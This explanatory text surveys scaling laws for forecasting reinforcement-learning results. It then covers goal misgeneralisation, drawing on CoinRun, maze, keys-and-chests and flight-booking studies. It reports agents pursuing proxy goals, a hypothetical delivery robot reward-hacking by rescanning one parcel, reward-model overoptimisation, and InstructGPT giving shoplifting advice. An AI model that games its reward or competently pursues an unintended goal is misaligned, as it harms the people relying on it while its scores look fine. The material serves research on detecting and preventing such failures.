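For single-player games, which have no opponent to beat, Hilton, Tang and Schulman proposed *intrinsic performance* in *Scaling Laws for Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023). An agent's intrinsic performance is the least training computation that would produce an equally good agent. If an agent scores 30 points, and reaching 30 points takes at least $10^{15}$ operations, its intrinsic performance is $10^{15}$. This replaces the uneven scale of points with a smooth one, and it helped the researchers work out how large a network to use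 for a given amount of computation. But as Zheng and colleagues point out, it can't be used to predict how well an agent will do, because a run that makes the best use of $10^{16}$ operations has an intrinsic performance of $10^{16}$ by definition, whatever it scores.

### Trading experience for computation

In *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025) also fix a return and ask how much data and computation an agent needs to reach it. They study agents such as DQN and SAC, which store their experience and so can learn from the same step many times. The *updates-to-data ratio*, σ (sigma), is the number of gradient updates per environment step. An agent with σ = 4 makes four updates after every step, each on a random sample of stored steps. It learns more from the same experience than an agent with σ = 1, but does more computation per step.

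Their law for the number of environment steps needed to reach a return $J$ is

$$D_J(\sigma) \approx D_J^{\min} + \left(\frac{\beta_J}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha_J}$$

The first term is the amount of experience the agent needs no matter how often it reuses that experience. The second term shrinks as the ratio rises. The constants come from pilot runs.

Suppose $D_J^{\min}$ is 100,000, the second term is 400,000 when σ = 1, and $\alpha_J$ is 0.5. Quadrupling σ then halves the second term. The last two columns combine steps and updates into one total, measured in updates, under two assumptions about how many updates a step is worth.

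| σ | Environment steps | Gradient updates | Total cost if a step costs 1 update | Total cost if a step costs 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1.0 million | 5.5 million |
| 4 | 300,000 | 1.2 million | 1.5 million | 4.2 million |
| 16 | 200,000 | 3.2 million | 3.4 million | 5.2 million |
| 64 | 150,000 | 9.6 million | 9.75 million | 11.1 million |

Raising σ from 1 to 4 saves 200,000 steps but adds 700,000 updates. That isn't worthwhile in a fast simulator, where steps take little time, but it may be on a physical robot, where every step takes time and wears out the joints. Very high ratios waste computation in both settings, because the agent needs at least 100,000 steps however much it reuses its data.

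The number of updates is only part of the computation, because each update also processes a batch. Rybkin and colleagues estimate the total number of arithmetic operations as

$$C = 10\,N B \sigma D$$

where $N$ is the number of weights in the network, $B$ is the best batch size for the chosen ratio and $D$ is the number of environment steps. The factor of 10 comes from the work done per weight for each stored step in the batch. An update runs the network forwards three times, at two operations each, and once backwards to compute the gradient, at four. The best batch size falls as σ rises, so computation grows more slowly than the number of updates.

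With the fitted constants, one can calculate that raising σ from 1 to 4 cuts the experience needed by about 45% and increases computation by about 40% for four MuJoCo tasks in OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of environments. In the DeepMind Control suite, another set of tasks with simulated bodies, the same change cuts the experience needed by only about 23% and increases computation by about 60%.

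### Choosing the batch size and learning rate

The law for data assumes that every run uses a suitable batch size and learning rate, and the suitable values depend on σ. Rybkin and colleagues fit a power law to each:

$$B^*(\sigma) \approx \left(\frac{\beta_B}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha_B}, \qquad \eta^*(\sigma) \approx \left(\frac{\beta_\eta}{\sigma}\right)^{\alpha_\eta}$$

The best batch size and the best learning rate both fall as the ratio σ rises. An agent with a high ratio trains on each stored step many times and may overfit to old data. Smaller batches reduce the number of repeats. Many large updates can also leave the network less able to learn later targets (a loss of *plasticity*), and a lower learning rate helps prevent this. In the fits for OpenAI Gym, doubling σ reduces both the best batch size and the best learning rate by about a fifth.

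People training a network on a fixed dataset usually have to adjust the batch size and learning rate together. In these experiments, the best batch size and learning rate were almost uncorrelated across different ratios, so the researchers could search for each separately, which saves many pilot runs.

The whole procedure has seven steps:

1. For several values of σ, train with a range of batch sizes and learning rates.
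2. Estimate the best batch size and learning rate for each σ. To reduce the effect of lucky runs, resample the seeds many times, pick the winner each time and average the winners.
3. Fit the two power laws to these estimates.
4. Train again with the fitted settings, using values of σ that span a factor of about 16.
5. Record how many steps each run took to reach the target return, and fit the law for data.
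6. Repeat the fit for several target returns, and work out which σ reaches each one at the lowest total cost. Fit a power law for the best σ at each budget.
7. Use the fitted laws to choose the settings for a larger run and to predict its cost.

The budget in step 6 is $F = C + \delta D$, where δ is the amount of computation counted as equivalent to one environment step, as in the last columns of the table above. The fitted exponents are between −0.5 and −0.6, so the ratio should be about 70% lower when the budget is ten times larger. This means the agent should use a larger share of a large budget to collect new experience.

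### Testing the forecasts on 12 tasks

Rybkin and colleagues tried the procedure on 12 tasks with three algorithms. They used SAC for four tasks in OpenAI Gym and BRO, a relative of SAC with a larger network, for seven tasks in DeepMind Control. For the last task, in which a robot arm pushes an object, they used PQL, a parallel version of Q-learning. That task comes from Isaac Gym, a simulator that can quickly produce billions of steps.

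They rescaled returns to run from 0 to 1,000. They held out the two largest budgets, which correspond to returns of 700 and 800, and predicted the best σ for them from the smaller budgets. In OpenAI Gym they also held out the two ratios that needed the most data, and separately the two that needed the most computation. They fitted the rules for batch size and learning rate on ratios from 1 to 8 and used them at 0.5 and 16. The rules did better than settings tuned for a single ratio, especially at high ratios.

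The researchers conclude that the laws extrapolate reliably, but they show this on graphs and give no error rate. The larger runs were also not very large. The networks had between 150,000 and 5 million weights, and the researchers leave tests over several orders of magnitude of computation to future work.

Returns often fall again after reaching a target, so before fitting the law, the researchers replaced each learning curve with the closest curve that never goes down. The law therefore predicts when the agent will first reach a given return, but the agent may not stay there.

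The constants also differ between tasks. Within each benchmark, tasks share the exponents for batch size and learning rate, but each has its own multipliers. In DeepMind Control, the constant that sets the overall amount of data ranges from 24,000 steps for swinging up a pole on a cart to 380,000 for making a humanoid stand. The method does not predict these numbers from a description of the task, so someone with a new task has to repeat the pilot runs. In OpenAI Gym, the pilot runs covered five learning rates, then 12 combinations of ratio and batch size, then two further ratios. Repeating them is worthwhile only if the final run needs much more data or computation than they do, or if the developer plans many final runs.

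### Adding the size of the network

Rybkin and colleagues kept the network the same size throughout each benchmark. *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL* (Fu, Rybkin and colleagues, 2025) adds a third term, $(b/N)^{\beta}$, to the law for data. $N$ is again the number of weights, and $b$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted for each target return.

A developer can reduce the amount of experience an agent needs by making more updates or using a larger network. Both have diminishing returns, so each computing budget has a best combination of the two.

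They also report error rates, which the earlier paper does not. Averaged over four tasks, the predicted amount of data was off by 10.0% for the combinations of σ and network size used in the fit, 14.9% for new combinations inside that range, and 18.0% for combinations outside it. If the law predicts 500,000 steps for a run outside the range, an error of 90,000 steps would be typical. That is accurate enough for planning and far better than the effective horizon's error of a factor of 31 for PPO, but this method requires a grid of training runs on every task.

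The researchers also compared ways of using more computation. Raising only σ took 26% more data on average than their recommended combination of the two, and enlarging only the network took 11% more. Many combinations were nearly as good as the best one. Whether σ or network size mattered more depended on the task.

Fu and colleagues also found that the best batch size depends on the network's size. Larger batches reduced a small network's error on the training data but increased its error on held-out data, a pattern they call *TD-overfitting*. TD stands for temporal difference, the gap between a Q-value and its target. In large networks, larger batches usually reduced both errors.

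To find the cause, they trained a second network alongside the main one to imitate the main network's targets. Even a much larger imitator did badly on held-out data when the main network was small, but a small imitator did fairly well when the main network was large. This suggests that the quality of the targets matters more than the capacity of the network learning from them.

Their formula for the best batch size is off by 49% on average, but this error does little harm. Batches two to four times larger than the formula recommends needed only 18% more data. An inaccurate prediction of a setting can still be useful if the result isn't sensitive to that setting, so it is better to judge these rules by the performance they lead to.

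### Predicting how good the agent will be

The laws so far predict how much data or computation an agent needs to reach a chosen return. A developer with a fixed budget may instead want to know how good the resulting agent will be. Zheng and colleagues study this in two environments, the Procgen shooting game StarPilot and the survival game Craftax. They use A2C, an algorithm that, like PPO, learns from fresh experience.

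To get around the unevenness of return, the researchers compare agents in pairs. Every agent plays the same reserved set of levels separately. For each pair, the agent with the higher return on a level wins that level, and a tie counts as half a win for each. The researchers then calculate Elo ratings from the win rates, setting the rating of an agent that acts at random to zero.

The best rating rose by about 240 points in StarPilot and 220 in Craftax with each tenfold increase in computation. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 240 points means winning about 80% of the time. The researchers report that the ratings extrapolated well to runs with up to a hundred times more computation, but mean return did not. A forecast of ratings is less informative than a forecast of return. It indicates that the larger agent will do better on four levels out of five, but not how much higher its return will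 be.

The researchers tested their rules for setting batch size and learning rate at ten times the computation used for fitting. At $10^{17}$ operations, the predicted settings gave a return of 32.0 in StarPilot, compared with 32.3 for the best combination in a grid search. In Craftax, the figures were 63.5 and 64.8. The fitted laws also imply that, with ten times the total computation, the network should use about 2.7 times as much computation per frame and train on about 3.7 times as many frames. The researchers used their laws to set up one Craftax run of $10^{19}$ operations, which scored 54.0%, a new record.

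### Reinforcement learning on language models

Developers apply reinforcement learning to a language model after it has learned from a large amount of text. In a typical setup, the model receives a mathematics problem and writes a solution, and a program rewards it if the final answer is correct. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) studied how the success rate in this setup grows with computation. They used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour).

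They measured the *pass rate*, the share of correct answers, on 1,000 problems set aside from the training collection, with 16 attempts at each. To predict it, they fitted a curve that levels off:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after an amount of computation $C$, $R_0$ is the pass rate at the start, and $A$ is the ceiling. $C_{mid}$ is the computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and $B$ sets how steep the curve is.

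In the main test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, leaving out the earliest part, when the pass rate follows a different pattern. The fitted ceiling on the pass rate was 0.645, and the actual rate levelled off near 0.65. Three repeated runs with a smaller batch suggest a margin of error of about 0.02 for the ceiling.

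The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the choice of formula. A power law fitted to the same data gave a ceiling of 1.0, meaning that the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the other curve still gave 0.645.

The match is impressive, but the test is easier than it looks. With the fitted values of 10,909 for $C_{mid}$ and 1.70 for $B$, the formula implies that the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 hours and 98% by 100,000. The pass rate could therefore rise by at most about 0.03 in the second half, so a prediction of no further improvement would also have been almost right.

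The method is probably more useful for comparing training recipes, because the recipe that looks best early on may have a lower ceiling. Increasing the batch size from 512 to 2,048 raised the fitted ceiling from 0.605 to 0.645, but it also raised $C_{mid}$ from 2,818 to 10,909 hours. According to the fitted curves, the small-batch run had made 73% of its eventual gain after 5,000 hours and the large-batch run only 21%, so a developer comparing them at that point would probably have chosen the smaller batch size despite its lower ceiling.

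In *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms*, Korkmaz (2026) similarly warns that, in reinforcement learning generally, the algorithms that rank highest with little data may not rank highest with a lot. Korkmaz argues that a line of research drew incorrect conclusions by assuming they would.

Small technical details can also change the performance ceiling. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A forecast based only on the task and the reward would not account for this effect.

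Some runs also collapse, which can't be predicted from a curve fitted to the stable part of the run. One recipe, based on the GRPO algorithm (a variant of PPO that compares several answers to the same problem), became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues found that training typically broke down when the model overran its length limit in 10–15% of its answers, so the rate of overruns is a useful warning sign.

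### Later tests on language models

Khatri and colleagues mostly tested their curve on problems like those in training. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, also tried to predict scores on other kinds of task. They trained a model with 14 billion weights for 200 steps, on mathematics alone or on mathematics and coding. They fitted the levelling-off curve to its scores and, separately, a straight line against the logarithm of computation. They then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation.

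Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly, but their predictions diverged afterwards. The model trained on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model's scores flattened out, as the levelling-off curve had predicted. The pilot data did not show which formula would work. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics problems and average scores but less reliable for coding and planning.

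To explain why both formulas fit, the researchers analyse a simplified model in which training mainly makes the language model choose valid solution strategies more often. In this model, the probability of choosing a valid strategy follows an S-shaped curve, and they prove that either formula closely approximates a short enough stretch of it. This result supports using the formulas over a limited range, but is also a reason not to extrapolate far.

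Another approach predicts the result of reinforcement learning from the language model's original training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compares models by their error in predicting held-out text before any reinforcement learning. Models with a lower error had higher pass rates after a given amount of reinforcement learning. This relationship became more consistent as that amount grew, and the error predicted scores after a lot of reinforcement learning better than scores just before it began. A developer could use the relationship to choose which model to train further, but would first have to fit it by running reinforcement learning on a range of models.

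### What a curve of return leaves out

All these methods assume that the trend in the pilot runs continues, which is not guaranteed. In Craftax, the best network size did not rise steadily with computation at the low end, so Zheng and colleagues left their smallest compute budget out of the fit. They link the irregularity to *ray interference*, in which progress on one part of a task holds back learning on another. If they had been able to do only the smallest runs, they might have extrapolated in the wrong direction. They conclude that scaling laws probably do not exist for every environment.

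Even an accurate forecast covers only the quantity it was fitted to. In some of Khatri and colleagues' small-batch runs, the pass rate on held-out training problems kept improving while scores on separate benchmarks stalled. A developer who tracked only the pass rate would have missed the stall.

The gap can be worse when the reward is a stand-in for what people want. Developers often train a *reward model*, a network that imitates human judgements, and use its scores as the reward. A policy trained against it for long enough tends to produce answers that the reward model overrates. The score then keeps rising while the true quality of the answers gets worse, an effect known as *reward-model overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023). Forecasting the decline requires a measure of true quality, since the reward model's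 scores do not show it.

A faulty reward can also cause a sudden change in behaviour that does not appear in the pilot runs. Suppose a simulated delivery robot earns a point each time it scans a parcel at the right address, and it learns to deliver ten parcels per episode. It could earn 12 points by scanning one parcel repeatedly, but this takes a particular sequence of eight actions, each chosen from six options. Random exploration finds that sequence about once in 1.7 million attempts. Pilot runs with 100,000 attempts will usually miss it, but a run with 10 million will almost certainly find it.

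A scaling law fitted to the pilot runs would predict a return of about 10, and the large run would reach 12. The forecast would be only 17% too low, about as accurate as Fu and colleagues' forecasts of how much data training needs, but nobody could tell from it that the robot would stop delivering parcels.

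## Finding what the training environments leave undecided

The delivery robot that scans one parcel over and over exploits a flaw in its reward, so its return goes up. An agent can also go wrong when the reward is exactly what the designers intended. It may learn a different goal that earned the same reward in training, and its return then falls in situations where the two goals call for different actions. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, the competent pursuit of an unintended goal outside the training distribution. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that one system can have both faults.

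A first step towards predicting goal misgeneralisation is to work out which goals the training levels leave undecided. Developers can do this before training, because it requires only a description of the levels and the reward.

### Listing the candidate goals in CoinRun

A CoinRun agent starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin at the far right. Touching the coin earns the only reward. One way to list the candidate goals is to write down what is always true when the agent earns that reward. The agent is touching the coin, it is as far right as it can go, it is next to the end wall, and the episode is over. The agent might learn any of these as its goal.

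The next step is to rule out any goal that an agent could achieve in training without earning the reward. Dying on an obstacle also ends the episode but earns nothing, so training discourages "end the episode". The other three goals lead to the same behaviour in every training level. "Go right" and "reach the wall" are *proxy goals*, which earn high reward in training but differ from the intended goal elsewhere.

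Finally, look for changes to the level that would make the remaining candidates come apart:

| Candidate goal | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin in the middle | End wall that the agent can walk through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall |
| Go right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Walks through the wall |

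Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give a precise definition. Take a level $\theta$, an intended goal $R$ and a proxy goal $\tilde R$, and let $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under goal $R$. The level is *non-distinguishing* if

$$\arg\max_\pi V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_\pi V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

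A level is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is not optimal for the intended one. Training on any other level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. Moving the reward does not always make a level distinguishing. If a mouse has to find cheese in a maze and walls block every path to the cheese, all policies earn zero reward, so the level is not distinguishing.

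### More levels can leave the same goals undecided

An agent trained on many different levels may still not have learned the right goal. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced CoinRun in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* to measure how many levels an agent needs to train on before it can handle new ones. They trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and on an unlimited supply, using a simple three-layer network and a deeper one. The table shows the percentage of levels the agents solved, averaged over five seeds.

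| Training levels | Three-layer: training levels | Three-layer: new levels | Deeper: training levels | Deeper: new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

After training on 100 levels, both networks failed a third of new levels. The deeper network almost closed the gap between training levels and new ones by 4,000 training levels, while the three-layer network still had a small gap at 16,000. In a maze task where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99.2% of those but 87.5% of new ones, and the gap closed only at about 128,000. So the number of training levels needed depends heavily on the task and the network.

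When an agent trained on 500 CoinRun levels, forcing it to take occasional random actions also improved its results on new levels, and this helped more than standard remedies for overfitting, such as penalising large weights.

But the coin was at the far right in the new levels too, so an agent that solves 98% of them could be following any of the three goals in the first table. Adding more levels of this kind makes the agent better at jumping over obstacles but doesn't determine which of these goals it learns.

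### What CoinRun agents do when the coin moves

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) tested whether agents trained on CoinRun had learned to seek the coin or to run to the end of the level. They trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, with the coin always beside the end wall, then placed it at random reachable spots. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding obstacles and enemies. The result was consistent across seeds.

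An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it on the way. To allow for this, the researchers calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The trained agents missed the real coin somewhat less often, so it may have influenced them slightly. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found almost the same average reward whether or not the coin was visible, so any influence was small.

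Both teams then varied the coin's position in training, which reduced goal misgeneralisation even though training on 100,000 ordinary levels had not. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, and that higher percentages helped further. Shah and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last 20% of every level. Their agent learned to find coins anywhere, including far to the left of where they had appeared in training.

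These tests rule out "get the coin" but don't distinguish "reach the wall" from "go right". Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The agent walked through the wall all 114 times it reached it, so "go right" is the better description.

PPO also trains a *critic*, which estimates how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and showing or hiding the coin made no discernible difference across 950 images. In levels with the passable wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall and then fell, yet the agent kept going. The critic had learned to assign high value to the wall, even though the policy trained with its help had learned to go right. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic's estimates would therefore have led to the wrong prediction.

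Even "go right" is only the best description so far, because an agent trying to get as far as possible from its starting point would also have walked through the wall. Starting the agent in the middle of a level, with open ground on both sides, could distinguish the two goals.

### Mazes, keys and chests

In their first maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese to random places, the mouse still went to the corner. They did not test other descriptions of the mouse's goal, such as "keep heading up and right", because they only needed to show that some plausible proxy goal existed.

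They then trained new agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and gradually enlarged the region. The agents got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they kept relying on the location until the region was quite large, even though "go to the corner" no longer earned the full reward in training. A list of candidate goals should therefore include those that earn nearly as much reward as the intended one, as well as those that earn exactly as much.

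In the second maze experiment, the agent's target was a yellow diagonal line placed at random, so location was no longer a clue. The test maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent had to choose between the familiar colour and the familiar shape. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, which excluded cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because the training reward fitted "find the line" and "find the yellow thing" equally well.

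The last experiment used mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest uses up a key and earns a reward, but collecting a key earns nothing. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which delayed the reward, and their return was much lower than in training.

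The agents seem to have learned to pursue keys for their own sake, which is a reasonable habit when keys are scarce. Excessive caution about running out of keys might also explain this behaviour, but agents sometimes spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of collected keys in the top right corner of the screen. An agent that pursued keys only to open chests would have no reason to do that.

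### Separating the wrong goal from a lack of skill

A low return in a new situation does not by itself show that an agent has the wrong goal, because it may simply have stopped functioning. Langosco and colleagues separate the two cases by comparing two explanations of the agent's path $\tau$ through the environment. One is that it came from an *agent*, a system pursuing some goal $R$. The other is that it came from a *device* $d$, a fixed rule that turns observations into actions without aiming at anything. The probability of the path under each explanation is

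$$p_{agt}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{dev}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

where $\eta$ gives the weight of each goal or device before anyone has seen the path. Goal misgeneralisation means that the return in the new environment is low and $p_{agt}$ is larger than $p_{dev}$ on average. If the return is low and $p_{dev}$ is larger, the failure is one of capability.

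They tried this definition on a 20 by 20 grid, with every accessible square as a possible goal. A path that led efficiently to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of coming from an agent, while a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route had a probability of 0.07. These are the right answers, but the researchers constructed the paths by rule instead of taking them from trained networks. They also say that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments and that sensible weights for the goals are hard to choose.

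Shah and colleagues use a definition that also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning. The system must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little further training would get it to do the task well. But it must fail at that task and succeed at some other one. Neither definition requires the network to represent a goal internally.

One of their examples shows both kinds of failure in the same agent. It had learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order in a simulated 3D world, usually alongside a bot that visited them in the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a failure of capability. When they replaced the helpful bot with one that visited the spheres in a bad order, the agent skilfully followed it from one penalty to the next and did far worse than an agent acting at random.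 The agent could see each penalty, but training had never given it a reason to stop following the bot.

For the same reason, better capabilities may not help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of its surroundings and a learned estimate of reward. If the reward estimate is wrong, improving the model of its surroundings makes the agent better at pursuing the wrong goal.

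### Cases beyond games

Shah and colleagues describe a case simple enough for the whole set of undecided goals to be calculated. An assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for cost, number of stops and night travel that explain a user's past choices. Alice has chosen twice. She first took a non-stop night flight with a cost of 7 over a night flight with one stop and a cost of 4, and over a daytime flight with one stop and a cost of 8. The second time, she took a non-stop night flight with a cost of 8 over similar one-stop flights with costs of 5 and 7. If the weights are $\theta_c$, $\theta_s$ and $\theta_n$, the choices imply only that

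$$\theta_s \le 3\theta_c, \qquad \theta_s \le \theta_n - \theta_c, \qquad \theta_s \le \theta_n + \theta_c$$

Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night travel, and they satisfy all three conditions. So do the weights 1, −5 and 2, which describe someone who likes expensive night flights. The weights 1, 2 and 5 also fit, although they describe someone who likes stops as well. Her choices therefore don't determine whether she likes or dislikes any of the three features. An assistant that learned the weights 1, −5 and 2 would correctly account for all her past bookings but could still book the worst flight on offer.

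In another case, the researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion weights, ten examples of a dialogue about sums such as *x* + *y* − 3. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model asked for their values before answering. Gopher also did well on sums with one or three unknowns. But when given 6 + 2, it tended to respond with "What's 6?", although its instructions said to answer once all values were known. The ten examples fit both "ask for what you need" and "ask at least one question first" equally well.

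Image classifiers have similar problems. One system for detecting skin cancer was more likely to label a lesion malignant if there was a ruler in the picture.

Behavior that training seems to have left undecided can also turn out to come from a flaw in the training signal. InstructGPT, a language model trained on human preferences, gave detailed advice on shoplifting. Perhaps its training contained so few harmful requests that it never had to learn the difference between being informative and being informative only when this does no harm. But the people who compared its answers were told to put helpfulness first. They may have preferred the harmful answers, in which case the model was trained to give them. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is right. Listing what training leaves undecided requires knowing what the reward would have been in the cases that matter, and that may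 be hard to find out when the reward comes from human feedback.

### Why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough

Placing the coin randomly in 2% of CoinRun's training levels made a large difference, but 2% may not be enough in other environments. Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse how the result depends on the share of distinguishing levels in training, which they call α.

Suppose a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese and 0 otherwise, and every maze is solvable. In training, the cheese is in the corner in 99% of mazes, so α is 0.01. After training, the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of mazes. One policy goes for the cheese but fails 2% of the time in any maze. Another always reaches the corner and never finds cheese anywhere else.

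| Policy | Average return in training | Average return afterwards | Largest regret in any maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to the cheese, fails 2% of the time | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Goes to the corner, never fails | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1 |

The corner policy earns the higher return in training. A perfect cheese-seeking policy would earn 1.00, but training rarely finds a perfect policy. If training stops anywhere within 0.02 of the best possible return, it could stop at either of the two policies compared here.

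The general theorem follows the same reasoning. If returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy goal perfectly loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each of the others, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training accepts any policy within ε of the best, it accepts the proxy policy whenever α is at most ε. The theorem shows only that training can produce the proxy policy. The likelihood depends on the inductive bias, which the analysis leaves out.

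The last column of the table suggests a remedy. *Regret* is the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the policy gets there:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Instead of maximising the average return over a fixed mix of levels, training can let an adversary choose the mix $\Lambda$ that makes the policy's regret as large as possible, and look for the policy that does best against it:

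$$\min_\pi \max_\Lambda G(\pi;\Lambda)$$

This is *minimax expected regret*. Against the corner policy, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese elsewhere, giving the policy a regret of 1. A perfect policy has zero regret everywhere, so any policy whose maximum regret is within 0.02 of the best achievable has a regret of at most 0.02 on every mix of mazes, including the one it meets after training. This rules out the corner policy, however rare the distinguishing levels were. The guarantee is weaker when the agent can't see which level it is in, since it may then be unable to act well in all of them.

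When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary minimise return instead of maximising regret, it mostly chose mazes where walls cut off the cheese. Every policy earns zero in those mazes, so the agent learned nothing from them. Regret in those mazes is also zero, so an adversary that maximises regret is not rewarded for choosing them.

### The grid-world experiments

No practical algorithm computes the minimax policy exactly, so the researchers tested approximations in three small grid worlds based on Langosco and colleagues' mazes. In one, the cheese is usually in the corner. In another, it is usually on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. The third has keys and chests. They trained PPO agents with α set to 0, 1, and values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

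With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, agents in the corner and keys-and-chests worlds pursued the proxy goal unless α was at least about 10%. In the dish world, an α of 1% was enough to prevent this. These thresholds, along with CoinRun's 2%, vary widely for such similar tasks, and the theory does not predict the threshold for a new task.

Longer training helped a little. In the dish world, agents trained with α at 0.1% gradually stopped misgeneralising after 200 million steps. With smaller values of α, even 1.5 billion steps did not match what most of the regret-based methods achieved in 200 million.

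One regret-based method, PLR⊥ (robust prioritised level replay), keeps a store of the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains the agent on them. The other, ACCEL, also makes small edits to the stored levels, such as adding a wall, to produce similar ones. Both usually picked distinguishing levels far more often than chance, and in the corner world all the versions tested worked with α at 1%. Training took about twice as long as with the ordinary method.

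The methods fell short in two ways. First, the adversary can use only levels that it can find. By a rough calculation from the researchers' settings, ordinary training covers about 1.6 million mazes, so with α at 1 in 100,000 only about 16 of them would be distinguishing. When distinguishing levels were rare enough, most versions failed to find or keep enough of them, and the agents misgeneralised. When there were none, the standard version of ACCEL could not create any because its edits never moved the cheese, but a version whose edits did move it succeeded.

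Second, the adversary needs the best possible return to estimate regret. In practice, it uses the highest return the agent has ever achieved in the level. In the keys-and-chests world, agents seldom got a high return by luck in the distinguishing levels, so the estimates of both the best return and the regret were too low. ACCEL then did worse than ordinary training. When the researchers supplied the true best return, calculated by exhaustive search, ACCEL worked in all three worlds at every nonzero share they tried. Such a search is possible in a small grid but not in most environments where people want to use reinforcement learning.

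The guarantee also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels that the adversary chooses. Designers are most likely to make mistakes in situations they seldom consider, so the adversary may choose levels where the reward is wrong.

### From candidate goals to a forecast

Listing candidates works only if someone thinks of the right ones, and another of Shah and colleagues' experiments shows how easy it is to miss one. An agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields for protection. In training, episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always around. In episodes of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields it no longer needed. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved correctly. The shorter training episodes had left undecided what the agent should do once the monsters were gone. Someone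 checking only the layout of the levels would have missed this, because it came from the length of the episodes.

Every training distribution has many such constant features. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant trained before the Covid-19 pandemic. It learns to book restaurants because its user has always met her friends there. Few designers would have listed "there is no pandemic" as a property of their training data.

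A search for levels with high regret can find some distinguishing levels without anyone naming the proxy goal, so it is useful for checking a list as well as for training. But it covers only levels that the generator or the edits can produce. Another option is to train several networks and look for situations where they disagree. This would have failed in CoinRun because agents with different seeds all ran to the right, and their agreement would have looked like evidence that they had learned the intended goal.

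Even a complete list of possible goals does not show which one the agent is most likely to learn. Shah and colleagues say their framework shows that both the intended and the unintended goal are possible, but does not predict which one training will produce. The experiments also don't show how often agents learn the wrong goal, because the researchers designed most of those experiments to produce that result.

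The simplest way to choose between candidates is to predict that the agent will keep doing exactly what it did in training. This baseline works for CoinRun, for the cheese in the corner, and for keys and chests, where the agents kept making the movements that had always earned reward. It gives no answer for the maze with the yellow gem and the red line, because both objects resemble the old target and both goals earned full reward in training. Even a forecaster who had listed every candidate would have had no basis for expecting the agent to choose the gem nine times out of ten.

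## Arguing from the training process to the likely goal

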